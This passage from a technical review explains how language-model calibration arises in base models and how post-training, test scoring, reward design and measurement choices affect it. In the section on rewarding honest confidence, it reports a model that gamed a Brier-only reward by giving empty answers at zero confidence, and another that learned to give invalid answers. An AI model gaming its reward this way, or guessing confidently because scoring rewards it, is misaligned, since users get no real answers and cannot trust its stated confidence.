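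The third step is needed because a model writes one token at a time. To make answers that mean Paris less likely, it has to adjust the probability of its first token, but "The" could begin an answer that names Paris or one that names Rome. The model therefore needs some estimate of which answer it will give before it generates the wording. This doesn't require information about whether Paris is correct. The researchers prove that a small addition to the network could make the adjustment if it had the model's confidence at each point in the answer, but they don't prove that training would produce this addition.

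The argument also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA, which concentrates on common misconceptions. But the argument can apply to each kind of question separately if the model can distinguish them. A model that recognises questions about birthdays could reduce its confidence on those alone, so overconfidence about birthdays would not persist just because underconfidence about capitals balanced it in the average.

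### Base models in the tests

The researchers tested the explanation in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two datasets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and two of mathematical problems, from primary school to competition level. SimpleQA's questions were hard for OpenAI's models when the dataset was built. Each model answered every question 50 times, after seeing five examples, and a separate language model grouped the factual answers by meaning.

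Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A weak base model can get most of SimpleQA wrong and still be calibrated, because its most common answer to a question makes up only a small share of its responses. One would expect this from a model that had lost most of what the obituaries contained but could still estimate reasonably well how often it is right.

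One experiment tested the third step more directly. The researchers added a small set of trainable parameters to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained them to predict, from the question alone, the spread of the model's own answers to primary-school mathematics problems. Where these predictions were accurate, the original model was well calibrated. However, the predictions were poor mainly when the model reasoned step by step before answering, so the correlation largely reflects the difference between answering with and without reasoning. It is weaker evidence about why some models that answer immediately might be better calibrated than others.

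Image classifiers are also trained by minimising a loss, but some are severely overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when training stops. Developers of language models stop before the loss on text held back from training rises, whereas developers of image classifiers often continue as long as accuracy improves, even if the loss on new images is rising.

### What post-training changes

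OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave an early example of post-training disturbing calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint its plot of the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. Before this training, the probability the model gave to an option closely matched how often the option was correct, but the match was much worse afterwards. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the plot covers only questions with a few fixed options.

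Nakkiran and colleagues found the same problem in open-ended answers from newer models. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version trained to imitate selected responses, and a version further trained with direct preference optimization, which teaches the model to favour whichever of two responses people or another model preferred. The third version was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

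This fits the explanation, because imitation uses the same loss as base model training, while preference training uses a different one. If people prefer one date to another, preference training raises the preferred date's probability relative to the other's. The size of the increase depends on the preferences and the strength of the training, and neither has to reflect how often such dates are right.

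Rewarding correct answers can also destroy calibration. Suppose a model gives 12 March a probability of 0.4 and two other dates 0.3 each, and that these probabilities are calibrated. If it samples its answer from these probabilities, it will be right 34% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34). If it always answers 12 March, it will be right 40% of the time. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one therefore pushes the model towards giving 12 March every time. Its answer frequency rises to 100% while its accuracy on such questions is still 40%, so the frequency no longer reflects its uncertainty.

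Imitation may harm calibration. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined Olmo 2, whose developers published versions from each stage of post-training. It measured confidence by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. On TriviaQA, the calibration error was 0.163 after training to imitate selected responses, 0.196 after preference training and 0.212 after a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. The paper reports that the base model was better calibrated than all three, and most of the increase in error on this measure came before preference training. The two studies used different models and different measures of confidence, so they do not show whether imitation is generally safe.

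### Tests that reward guessing

The limit based on singletons applies to base models. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way standard tests are scored helps explain why models still state falsehoods after post-training, since developers want their models to do well on these tests. If a test gives 0 points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", even guessing a birthday with 3% confidence has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

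Kalai and his co-authors compare two hypothetical models with the same knowledge. One says when it is uncertain and never states a falsehood, while the other guesses whenever it is uncertain. The model that guesses scores higher on any test that gives no credit for "I don't know", and nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined give none. The tenth, WildBench, grades responses on a scale and might still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

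"Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends adding its proposed penalties for wrong answers to the main tests. It argues that adding more tests for false statements would probably not be enough, because a model that did well on those could still be outscored on all the others.

The argument identifies an incentive, but does not measure how much of any particular model's behaviour results from it. A model could also guess without being overconfident, for example by giving its best guess at a date and adding that it is only 3% sure. But the usual scoring gives no credit for stating that confidence, so training for high scores does not reward the model for stating it accurately.

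### Reasoning before answering

According to the third step of the explanation, calibration should suffer when a model can't predict its answer in advance, which is usually the case when it has to work through a hard problem. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this only on the two mathematical datasets, where models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step. The base models were well calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately, so the poor calibration was caused by the reasoning rather than the subject.

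Base models that reasoned were underconfident. On a primary-school problem, a model might reach the right answer in 35 of 50 attempts and make a different mistake in each of the other 15. Its confidence in the right answer would be only 0.7, although the most common answer to problems like this is nearly always right. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on the primary-school problems, but they were overconfident on the competition problems.

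These tests do not cover questions of fact. A model that can retrieve a birthday only by reasoning about it might also be unable to predict its answer in advance, and the theory would then give no reason to expect calibration. The theory predicts fewer calibration problems for facts that the model recalls at once, because they require little reasoning.

Reasoning can have the opposite effect on stated confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compares models trained to reason at length with ordinary ones. The reasoning models' stated confidence became more accurate as they reasoned, but the ordinary models' did not. The improvement depended on considering alternatives and revisiting earlier steps, and ordinary models improved similarly when examples in the prompt led them to do the same. This result is compatible with the mathematical tests because the theory concerns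 what a model can predict before it begins reasoning, whereas a model that has finished can take its own work into account when it states a confidence.

However, training a model to reason may make it worse at recognising which facts it doesn't know. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that such training improved the calibration of stated confidence on tasks that require reasoning. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, training on written-out reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. But on tests of factual knowledge, reasoning models answered "I don't know" much less often, a problem the researchers associate with smaller models. This matters here because a model can't work out a birthday by reasoning alone if it hasn't stored it.

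### Rewarding honest confidence

One way to repair calibration is to change the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and finally a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward combines a point for a correct answer with a penalty taken from the Brier score:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

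Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Subtracting this from the expected point, p, gives

expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero if the model reports q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model should report p. Its expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be right. If its most probable date has a probability of 0.4, it should give that date and report 0.4.

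Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest model's expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0 or 1. A model can therefore get the maximum on every question by writing nonsense and reporting a confidence of 0. A model trained on the penalty alone did almost exactly this. It gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so it had perfect calibration and no correct answers.

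The choice of scoring rule also matters. The logarithmic score, the basis of the loss for base models, is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score. But if it replaces the Brier penalty in the combined reward, an honest answer with probability p of being correct earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average. This is negative whenever p is between 0 and about 0.65, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. An honest attempt at an obscure birthday would therefore earn less on average than a deliberately wrong answer. In an artificial guessing game with five options, a model trained with the logarithmic version learned to give an invalid answer nearly every time, while one trained with the Brier version guessed correctly in 34.4% of cases. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version did not lead to this behavior, but its results were slightly worse.

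For their main experiment, Damani and his co-authors trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts from two passages. They supplied passages with each question but often removed one or both of the relevant ones, so that the model could not answer some questions reliably. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA, where it had to answer from memory.

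| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: Brier score | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The base model's errors are large even though base models did well in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests. The results differ because this model had to state its confidence as a number, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues inferred confidence from repeated answers. The model rewarded only for correct answers nearly always reported a confidence above 0.9. Its Brier score of 0.37 is what a model with 63% accuracy would get by always claiming certainty.

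The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. It did less to help the model sort right answers from wrong ones. A model that reported 0.62 confidence for every answer would have a Brier score of about 0.235, not much worse than the trained model's 0.21. On the other datasets, the calibration error still averaged 0.21, and Damani and his co-authors describe such errors as often high in absolute terms. That average includes math and science tests, so it does not isolate performance on recalled facts.

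Changing the reward reduced calibration error much more than asking for an analysis of uncertainty. Giving the model rewarded only for correctness the same instructions to analyse its answer lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis.

They also tried a reward closer to what Kalai and colleagues recommend, with 1 point for a right answer, half a point for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. This teaches a model to distinguish answers it considers more than 50% likely to be right from those it considers less likely, but gives it no reason to distinguish 60% confidence from 90%. When the researchers then made the model answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error was 0.31. Such scoring may discourage guessing, but it does not by itself teach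 a model to report degrees of confidence.

### Borrowing confidence from the base model

Tan and colleagues leave the assistant unchanged and estimate its confidence using the base model it was trained from. In the simpler of their two methods, the assistant answers a question, and the base model then receives both the question and the answer. The confidence estimate is the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens.

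Running the base model alongside the assistant takes a lot of compute, so the other method approximates the base model's output. Just before a model produces token probabilities, its internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers trained a linear map to convert the assistant's list into the one the base model would have had for the same text. They then fed the converted list into the base model's final layer, which turns it into token probabilities. Neither method requires knowing which answers are correct.

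The table gives calibration errors for three assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

| Assistant and dataset | Assistant's own probabilities | Base model's probabilities | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 |
| Llama 3.1, Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 |
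| Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.139 |
| Qwen2.5, Natural Questions | 0.556 | 0.316 | 0.338 |
| Olmo 2, TriviaQA | 0.212 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Olmo 2, Natural Questions | 0.440 | 0.230 | 0.271 |

Both methods reduced the error in every case, but on Natural Questions it was still between 0.23 and 0.34. A standard correction that rescales the assistant's probabilities, using questions with known answers, did much better there, with an error of 0.046 for Llama 3.1. But it worked considerably less well on datasets it wasn't fitted to, while the linear map worked about equally well on new datasets and the one used to fit it.

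An average of token probabilities should be treated with caution because it is not the probability of an answer. If the two tokens of "12 March" have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, the average is 0.3, but the probability of the date is 0.05. If the model instead writes "She was born on 12 March" and gives each of the first four words a probability near 1, the average rises to about 0.77, although the probability of the date is still about 0.05. The use of this average may also explain why Tan and colleagues found smaller errors with larger Qwen2.5 models, from 0.112 at 7 billion parameters to 0.044 at 72 billion, while Nakkiran and colleagues found no effect of size in base models.

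### Does a repaired number report a credence?

A calibrated number attached to an assistant's answer does not necessarily measure the assistant's own confidence. The simpler method in *BaseCal*, for example, takes the number from a different network, the base model. If the assistant answers "12 March" and the base model gives that date a low probability, that probability has no influence on the assistant, which has already answered.

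The linear map is a harder case because it starts from the assistant's own activity. Tan and colleagues conclude that post-training does not entirely remove the information needed for calibration. Their results support this, but a network can contain information that does not affect what it does. The assistant still writes its answers from its original activity, and the converted activity is used only to produce a number. Someone who thinks of credences as causes of behaviour would want evidence that the assistant itself uses this information.

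The model trained with the Brier penalty does state its own confidence. The derivation shows that it should report the probability p that its answer is right, but p needs interpreting for a settled fact because, as Damani and colleagues point out, an answer is either right or wrong once the model has given it. For a predictor with limited information, the best report is the share of right answers among the cases it can't tell apart. If a model can tell only that a question asks for an obscure birthday, and it gets 3% of those right, the reward favours reporting 3%. It could learn this from its record on such questions, without using whatever led it to answer 12 March.

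A model can also learn to give calibrated confidence in another model's answers. Damani and his co-authors trained a second model to judge whether answers from the model rewarded only for correctness were right. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.07, close to the 0.03 of the model that judged its own answers. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that a stated confidence reflects an internal state of the model that answered. Self-assessment had a larger advantage on the other datasets, with a Brier score of 0.21 compared with 0.27 for the separate judge. The model that judged itself may have been using information about its own answers, but the two models were also trained differently.

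The model's stated confidence usually changed little when it analysed the same answer several times, as one would expect of a credence. But on unfamiliar datasets, the confidences it gave to competing answers in separate attempts often added up to more than 100%, which can't happen in a coherent set of credences. For instance, it might be 70% sure that the answer was 12 March in one attempt and 60% sure that it was 5 June in another.

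Even if a number guides later behaviour, it might not have existed before the model worked it out. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) distinguishes between a model that reads its confidence from a hidden state and one that has to explore its possible answers first. In the second case, the reasoning could create a credence as well as report one. A researcher could test whether the model then uses that credence by checking whether it declines bets on answers it holds at 0.3 and gives up those answers more readily than ones it holds at 0.9. In the experiments that used the repaired numbers, outside programs made the decisions by discarding low-confidence answers or giving more weight to high-confidence ones.

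## Reading confidence from answer probabilities and repeated answers

A researcher can infer a model's confidence from its answers in two ways. She can ask "Was the woman in the obituary born on 12 March?" and read the probability the model assigns to "Yes", or she can ask "When was the woman in the obituary born?" 100 times and count how many answers give 12 March.

The two methods differ mainly in that the yes-or-no question tests whether the model recognises a date, while the open question tests whether it can recall one. If the researcher asked the yes-or-no question many times, the share of "Yes" replies would approach the probability she had read off. Counting is also imprecise. If a model answers 12 March 4% of the time, that date will appear fewer than two or more than six times in about one of every five runs of 100 samples.

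### From "Yes" to a credence

Keeling and Street consider and reject three rules, which they call bridge principles, for turning token probabilities into a credence in a claim. Suppose we ask a model whether the woman was born on 12 March, and it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70, "probably" 0.12 and "No" 0.10. Other ways of agreeing, such as "Sure", get 0.05 in total, and irrelevant words, such as "triangle", get 0.03.

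The simple principle uses the probability of a single token:

credence = P("Yes") = 0.70

However, "Sure" means the same as "Yes" here. If the model moved 0.30 of its probability from "Yes" to "Sure", it would agree just as often, but its credence would fall to 0.40 under this principle. The additive principle avoids this problem by including every way of agreeing:

credence = P("Yes") + P(other ways of agreeing) = 0.70 + 0.05 = 0.75

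The difficulty now is "triangle". An agent's credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 1, but here they add up to 0.85, because the model gives some probability to words that neither agree nor disagree. The normalised principle, which is the formula that Hofweber and colleagues propose, divides by the total for agreeing and disagreeing:

credence = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree)) = 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.10) ≈ 0.88

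Normalising over "Yes" and "No" leaves out "probably" as well as irrelevant words like "triangle". Keeling and Street object that "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" also express attitudes to the claim. If "Yes" counts because of its meaning, these words should count too. Leaving them out can greatly change the result. If a model gave "probably" a probability of 0.98, and "Yes" and "No" 0.01 each, its normalised credence in 12 March would be 0.5, although nearly all its replies would favour that date.

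One could treat "probably" as a confidence of 0.8 and include it in the sum, which gives (0.75 + 0.12 × 0.8) / 0.97, or about 0.87. A value of 0.6 would give 0.85, so the choice hardly matters here. But Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability of a word with the degree of confidence it expresses. The weighted sum also treats every "Yes" as complete certainty, and people often say yes when they are only fairly sure.

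### Temperature and sampling settings

The result also depends on settings that the user chooses. Before its final step, a network has a score x for each token. Software turns the scores into probabilities using a number T, called the temperature:

p(token) = e^(x/T) / (sum of e^(x/T) over all tokens)

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a high temperature spreads it more evenly. Users can also exclude unlikely tokens with top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most likely tokens, or top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. The table shows how often a model would give each of three dates under different settings, treating each date as a single token.

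| Setting | 12 March | 5 June | 1 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, all tokens | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Temperature 0.5, all tokens | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Temperature 2, all tokens | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% |
| Temperature 1, top-p with p = 0.75 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Temperature close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The model's parameters are the same in every row, so a credence that belongs to the model should be the same too. Keeling and Street suggest that temperature 1 is the least arbitrary choice because developers typically use it in training. Training compares the model's probabilities at temperature 1 with real text and gradually corrects them. For the same reason, Keeling and Street recommend top-p sampling with p = 1, which excludes no tokens.

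This argument is good for base models but weaker for assistants, because rewarding correct answers can concentrate a model's probability on its most probable answer, much as a low temperature would. Setting the temperature to 1 afterwards does not undo this.

Even when the sampling settings don't distort the spread of answers, Keeling and Street find no mechanism that would make it reflect a model's credences. A person who was 50% confident that a date was 12 March and 30% confident that it was 5 June would answer 12 March every time if asked for her best guess. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect a base model's answer frequencies to match its accuracy, but no reason to think those frequencies are credences.

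### Choosing from a list of answers

Researchers who only want an accurate number can choose whatever temperature works best. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) did this with early language models, including T5, BART and GPT-2, in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*. For multiple-choice questions, they computed the probability of each listed answer and divided it by the total for the list. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, one model gave "respiration" a share of 1.00 and the correct answer, "photosynthesis", 0.00, although this fact is in any biology textbook.

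Their main model, a 3-billion-parameter version of T5 with further training on question answering, got 76.9% of the multiple-choice test questions right, with a calibration error of 0.095. On a harder set the error was 0.222. The researchers lowered the 0.095 to 0.044 by combining more training, a fitted temperature, passages from Wikipedia and several wordings of each answer, though accuracy fell by about two points. The wordings mattered because the model could give the same correct answer very different probabilities depending on how it was phrased. For example, it gave "devoted" a probability of 0.04 but "dedicated" 0.94. The researchers added up the probabilities of paraphrases, which follows the same reasoning as the additive principle.

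Dividing an answer's probability by the total for a list of answers makes confidence depend on what else is on the list. If a model gives 12 March 3% and 5 June 1%, and the list contains only those two dates, its confidence in 12 March becomes 75%. Kissling and colleagues tested how the number of options affects calibration, using relations with 60 possible answers each. For models with fewer than a billion parameters, calibration error fell considerably as the researchers added wrong options. For larger models, the error stopped changing after 15 to 20 options.

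Their main experiment compared six ways of estimating confidence on 7,731 facts from Wikidata, using 29 models. The models chose between statements such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". Suppose a model prefers one answer under three of five phrasings, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Simple agreement gives a confidence of 3/5, or 0.6. The method that usually performed best adds the three confidences and divides by five, which gives 0.48. The table compares Brier scores, where lower is better.

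| Model | One phrasing | Simple agreement | Average over five phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 0.218 | 0.247 | 0.113 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 0.155 | 0.153 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.130 | 0.110 | 0.076 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.185 | 0.117 | 0.084 |

Kissling and colleagues conclude that simple agreement is not enough to capture confidence, but in the three larger models here, agreement did better than a single phrasing, though not always by much. Part of this improvement may come from which answers the researchers scored. When the five phrasings led to different answers, they scored the one the model had chosen with the lowest confidence. Such answers are probably wrong more often, and low confidence in a wrong answer earns a good Brier score.

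### Judging whether a claim is true

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had models propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. Their measure, P(True), is the probability a model gives to "True" when given the question and the proposed answer, so it applies the simple bridge principle to a model's own answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the study's main result was that models became better calibrated as developers used more computing power to train them.

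Kadavath and his co-authors also trained models to estimate, from a question alone, the probability that they can answer it. This probability is called P(IK), short for "I know". A low P(IK) for the woman's birthday would mean that the model assigns a low probability to getting the date right, but it would not show what probability the model assigns to 12 March or any other date.

*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compared P(True) with other measures on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, using 24 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The calibration error of P(True) averaged 0.339. Dividing P(True) by the combined probability of "True" and "False" reduced the error to 0.206. With this change, a true claim received higher confidence than a false one 69% of the time, up from 59%. The normalised principle thus gives a more useful number than the simple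 one, even if neither number is a credence.

Their own method reverses the question. It measures how probable a statement is after text that introduces it as factual, and how probable the same statement is after text that introduces it as false. An unusual name lowers both probabilities, so its effect largely cancels out when the two are compared. The confidence is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + a))

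where d is the average log probability per token under the factual introduction minus the average under the false one, and a is the logarithm of the ratio of true to false claims that the researcher expects. Suppose the averages for "She was born on 12 March" are −2.0 and −2.4, so that d is 0.4. If the researcher expects half the claims to be true, a is 0 and the confidence is 0.60. If she expects only one in ten to be true, a is −2.2 and the confidence falls to 0.14.

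The formula comes from Bayes' theorem, but the theorem uses the probability of the whole statement rather than an average over its tokens. For a ten-token statement, the full difference is 4 instead of 0.4, and the confidence with a = 0 would be 0.98. Averaging therefore keeps the results closer to 0.5, and Srey and colleagues describe them as approximations.

The method had the lowest average calibration error, at 0.115. But the best competing measure, a rescaled probability of the statement, averaged 0.129 and did better in six of the eight languages. The new method's advantage came mainly from Hindi and Thai, where its Brier scores were close to 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5. In those languages, it was well calibrated partly because its estimates contained little information about which statements were true.

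The method also requires the researcher to estimate what share of the claims are true. When Srey and colleagues assumed an even split but made the real split as uneven as nine to one, the calibration error rose from about 0.1 to 0.4. When they used the correct share, the error fell to as little as 0.04. This makes it hard to interpret the result as the model's own credence, which should not change because someone adds false statements to a test.

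### Counting repeated answers

Wei et al. asked four OpenAI models each question in their SimpleQA benchmark 100 times at temperature 1. They compared how often each model gave its most common answer with how often that answer was right. Accuracy rose with frequency in all four models, and the two were roughly equal for o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024. GPT-4o got only 38.2% of the questions right in the main test, so how often a model repeats an answer can help indicate whether the answer is right even when the model is often wrong. All four models overstated their confidence, however, when asked to give it as a percentage.

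The researchers grouped answers by matching their text. This can split "12 March" and "March 12" into separate groups and so understate the model's confidence. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups answers by meaning instead. As Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) explain in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, two answers belong together if each implies the other. "12 March" and "March 12" pass this test, but "12 March" and "in March" do not, because someone born in March need not have been born on the 12th. The measure then summarises how widely the groups are spread:

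semantic entropy = −(sum over groups of share × ln(share))

The entropy is 0 if every answer has the same meaning. It is 0.69 if half the answers give 12 March and half give 5 June, and 1.84 if half give 12 March and the rest are divided equally among ten other dates. The frequency of 12 March is 0.5 in both of the last two cases, so the entropy adds information about the alternatives. But it is not the probability that any particular answer is right, since it is also 0 when a model gives the same wrong date 100 times.

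### The prompt around the answer

Researchers often calculate an answer's probability under a different prompt from the one that produced it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured how much this matters, using five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions. The models first answered under a prompt that asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Keeping these answers fixed, the researchers calculated the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities, once after the bare question and once after the original prompt. This mean does not penalise longer answers.

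The same answers scored an average of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. The models' average confidence exceeded their accuracy in all 20 combinations of model and question set after the original prompt, but was below it in 18 of them after the bare question. A simple rescaling can't reconcile the two sets of scores, because the prompt also changed which answers ranked highest. A right answer scored above a wrong one 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time after the original prompt.

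A likely explanation is that a bare question can be answered in many ways. A model may be confident of the date but likely to begin its reply with "She was born", which leaves little probability for "12 March". The researchers' other tests fit this explanation. Moving the label "Answer:" from the end of the question to the start of the reply made little difference, but telling the model to give only a short guess made a large one.

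The choice of prompt can also affect which method appears to work better. In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the prompt reversed which had the lower calibration error, token probabilities or the models' stated confidence. Kim and Kang then examined 12 published studies comparing the two kinds of confidence. For 4 of the 15 methods in these studies, the paper did not fully specify the prompt and the position of the answer. Two papers could therefore report different confidence for the same model only because they differed in these details. Kim and Kang recommend measuring confidence under the prompt with which people will use it. This makes sense for practical warnings, but it does not identify which prompt, if any, reveals a credence.

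### What a spread of answers means for a settled claim

A model may give several different answers because it is unsure of the fact, because it recalls the fact only under some prompts, or because the question has more than one acceptable answer. Wei and colleagues tried to exclude questions with several answers from SimpleQA, but they still estimate that about 3% of its questions or reference answers are faulty. One question asked when an exhibition had shown John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which it did in both 2014 and 2015. Another asked when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve, but reputable sources disagree about the date.

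Suppose a model is asked when the exhibition showed the car, and it answers "2014" half the time and "2015" half the time. Its semantic entropy is 0.69, the same as if it gave two different birthdays for one woman equally often. Asking about each answer separately can distinguish the cases. A reader with perfect recall would be nearly certain that the exhibition showed the car in 2014 and nearly certain that it did in 2015, so her credences would add up to almost 2. Her credences in the woman's two possible birthdays can't add up to more than 1. The test is less reliable for a model, because its confidences may be incoherent.

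A researcher can detect unstable recall by rephrasing the question, since a date the model has stored may be likely under one phrasing and unlikely under others. Averaging the probabilities would hide this difference. If the model gave the date a probability of 90% under one phrasing and 3% under each of four others, the average would be about 20%, which does not match its confidence under any of them.

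Manchingal and colleagues argue that a single probability distribution cannot separate a model's ignorance from real ambiguity in a question. They therefore train several small sets of additional parameters for the same model, each with different settings, and compare the resulting versions. The system commits to an answer only if every version gives it a higher probability than any version gives to any alternative. On multiple-choice questions, it committed to an answer 73% to 91% of the time and was right in 89% to 98% of those cases.

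In the Rolls-Royce example, all the versions might give each year about 50%. If they were instead guessing between two dates, some might give 12 March 90% and others 10%. The system would not commit to an answer in either case, but the probabilities would vary much more between versions in the second. However, the versions share the same original training. If the woman's birthday was never stored during that training, they might all spread their probability thinly over the days of the year, and give similar probabilities because none of them has the date.

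## Confidence the model states in words

Most people who use an assistant can't see its token probabilities and won't ask it the same question 100 times, but they can ask how sure it is. If it replies "I'm 90% sure", the model has generated the "90" the same way it generates the rest of its reply, and the number need not reflect anything inside the network. It might still match the model's accuracy, or the probabilities the model assigns to its answer.

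### Ways of asking

The most direct method is to ask for an answer and a confidence in the same reply. Wei and colleagues, for example, asked models for a best guess and the percentage confidence that it was correct. A researcher can instead get the answer first and ask about confidence in a second message. Another option is to ask for several candidates with a probability for each, such as 12 March at 50%, 5 June at 20% and 1 January at 5%, and treat the most probable one as the model's answer. The model can also choose a phrase instead of a number, from a list that runs from "almost certain" to "almost no chance".

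Checking the calibration of phrases such as "likely" requires converting them into numbers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried two conversions. The first used the probabilities that 123 survey respondents associated with each phrase. The second used how often the model was right when it used a phrase, measured on separate questions. If its "likely" answers were right 60% of the time, "likely" counted as 0.6. On science questions, GPT-3.5 had a calibration error of 0.166 with the survey's numbers and 0.064 with the measured ones. But the second conversion would work just as well if the model used colours instead of phrases, so the lower error is weak evidence of what the model means by "likely".

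### Early results

In 2022 Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence after answering arithmetic problems. In the training examples, the stated confidence was GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of problem. The trained model was still moderately calibrated on new types of problem, so a model can learn to put calibrated confidence into words. However, a model doesn't learn from such examples to tell right answers from wrong ones within a type, and the study tested arithmetic rather than recall of facts.

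Tian and colleagues tested five assistants, without training them further, on trivia from TriviaQA, science exam questions from SciQ, and the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. The table shows calibration errors for TriviaQA and SciQ. The researchers mention squared gaps in their definition of calibration error, so these figures are best compared with one another.

| Model | TriviaQA: answer frequency | TriviaQA: stated, one guess | TriviaQA: stated, four guesses | SciQ: answer frequency | SciQ: stated, one guess | SciQ: stated, four guesses |
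|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Later papers often cite this work for the finding that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human feedback. Many companies didn't provide token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from ten sampled answers. These estimates are an easy standard to beat, because training on feedback can make a model repeat one answer far more often than its accuracy justifies. For the Claude models, the researchers also sampled with top-p at 0.7, which tends to make the most common answer look more dominant.

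Asking for four guesses helped most on the science questions. Tian and colleagues took the idea from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. But GPT-3.5's confidence was hardly more useful for identifying its most accurate answers (0.763 on the researchers' measure, compared with 0.744 for one guess), so most of the improvement came from lower stated confidence overall. Asking about confidence in a second message made GPT-3.5's calibration worse, with an error of 0.131 on TriviaQA and 0.340 on SciQ. On TruthfulQA, even GPT-4 had an error of 0.350 with one guess.

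Wei and colleagues found that four OpenAI models overstated their confidence on SimpleQA, though the models were more accurate when they stated higher percentages, and the larger models overstated less than the smaller ones. The way the researchers chose the questions may explain part of the overstatement. They kept a question only if at least one of four responses, mostly from versions of GPT-4, was wrong, and a model that is calibrated on ordinary trivia would tend to look overconfident on questions selected this way. The selection can't explain all of it, because o1-preview's answer frequencies roughly matched its accuracy on the same questions.

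### Models of 2026

Small assistants still state confidence that carries almost no information. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), when a prompt simply asks for a percentage, models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right.

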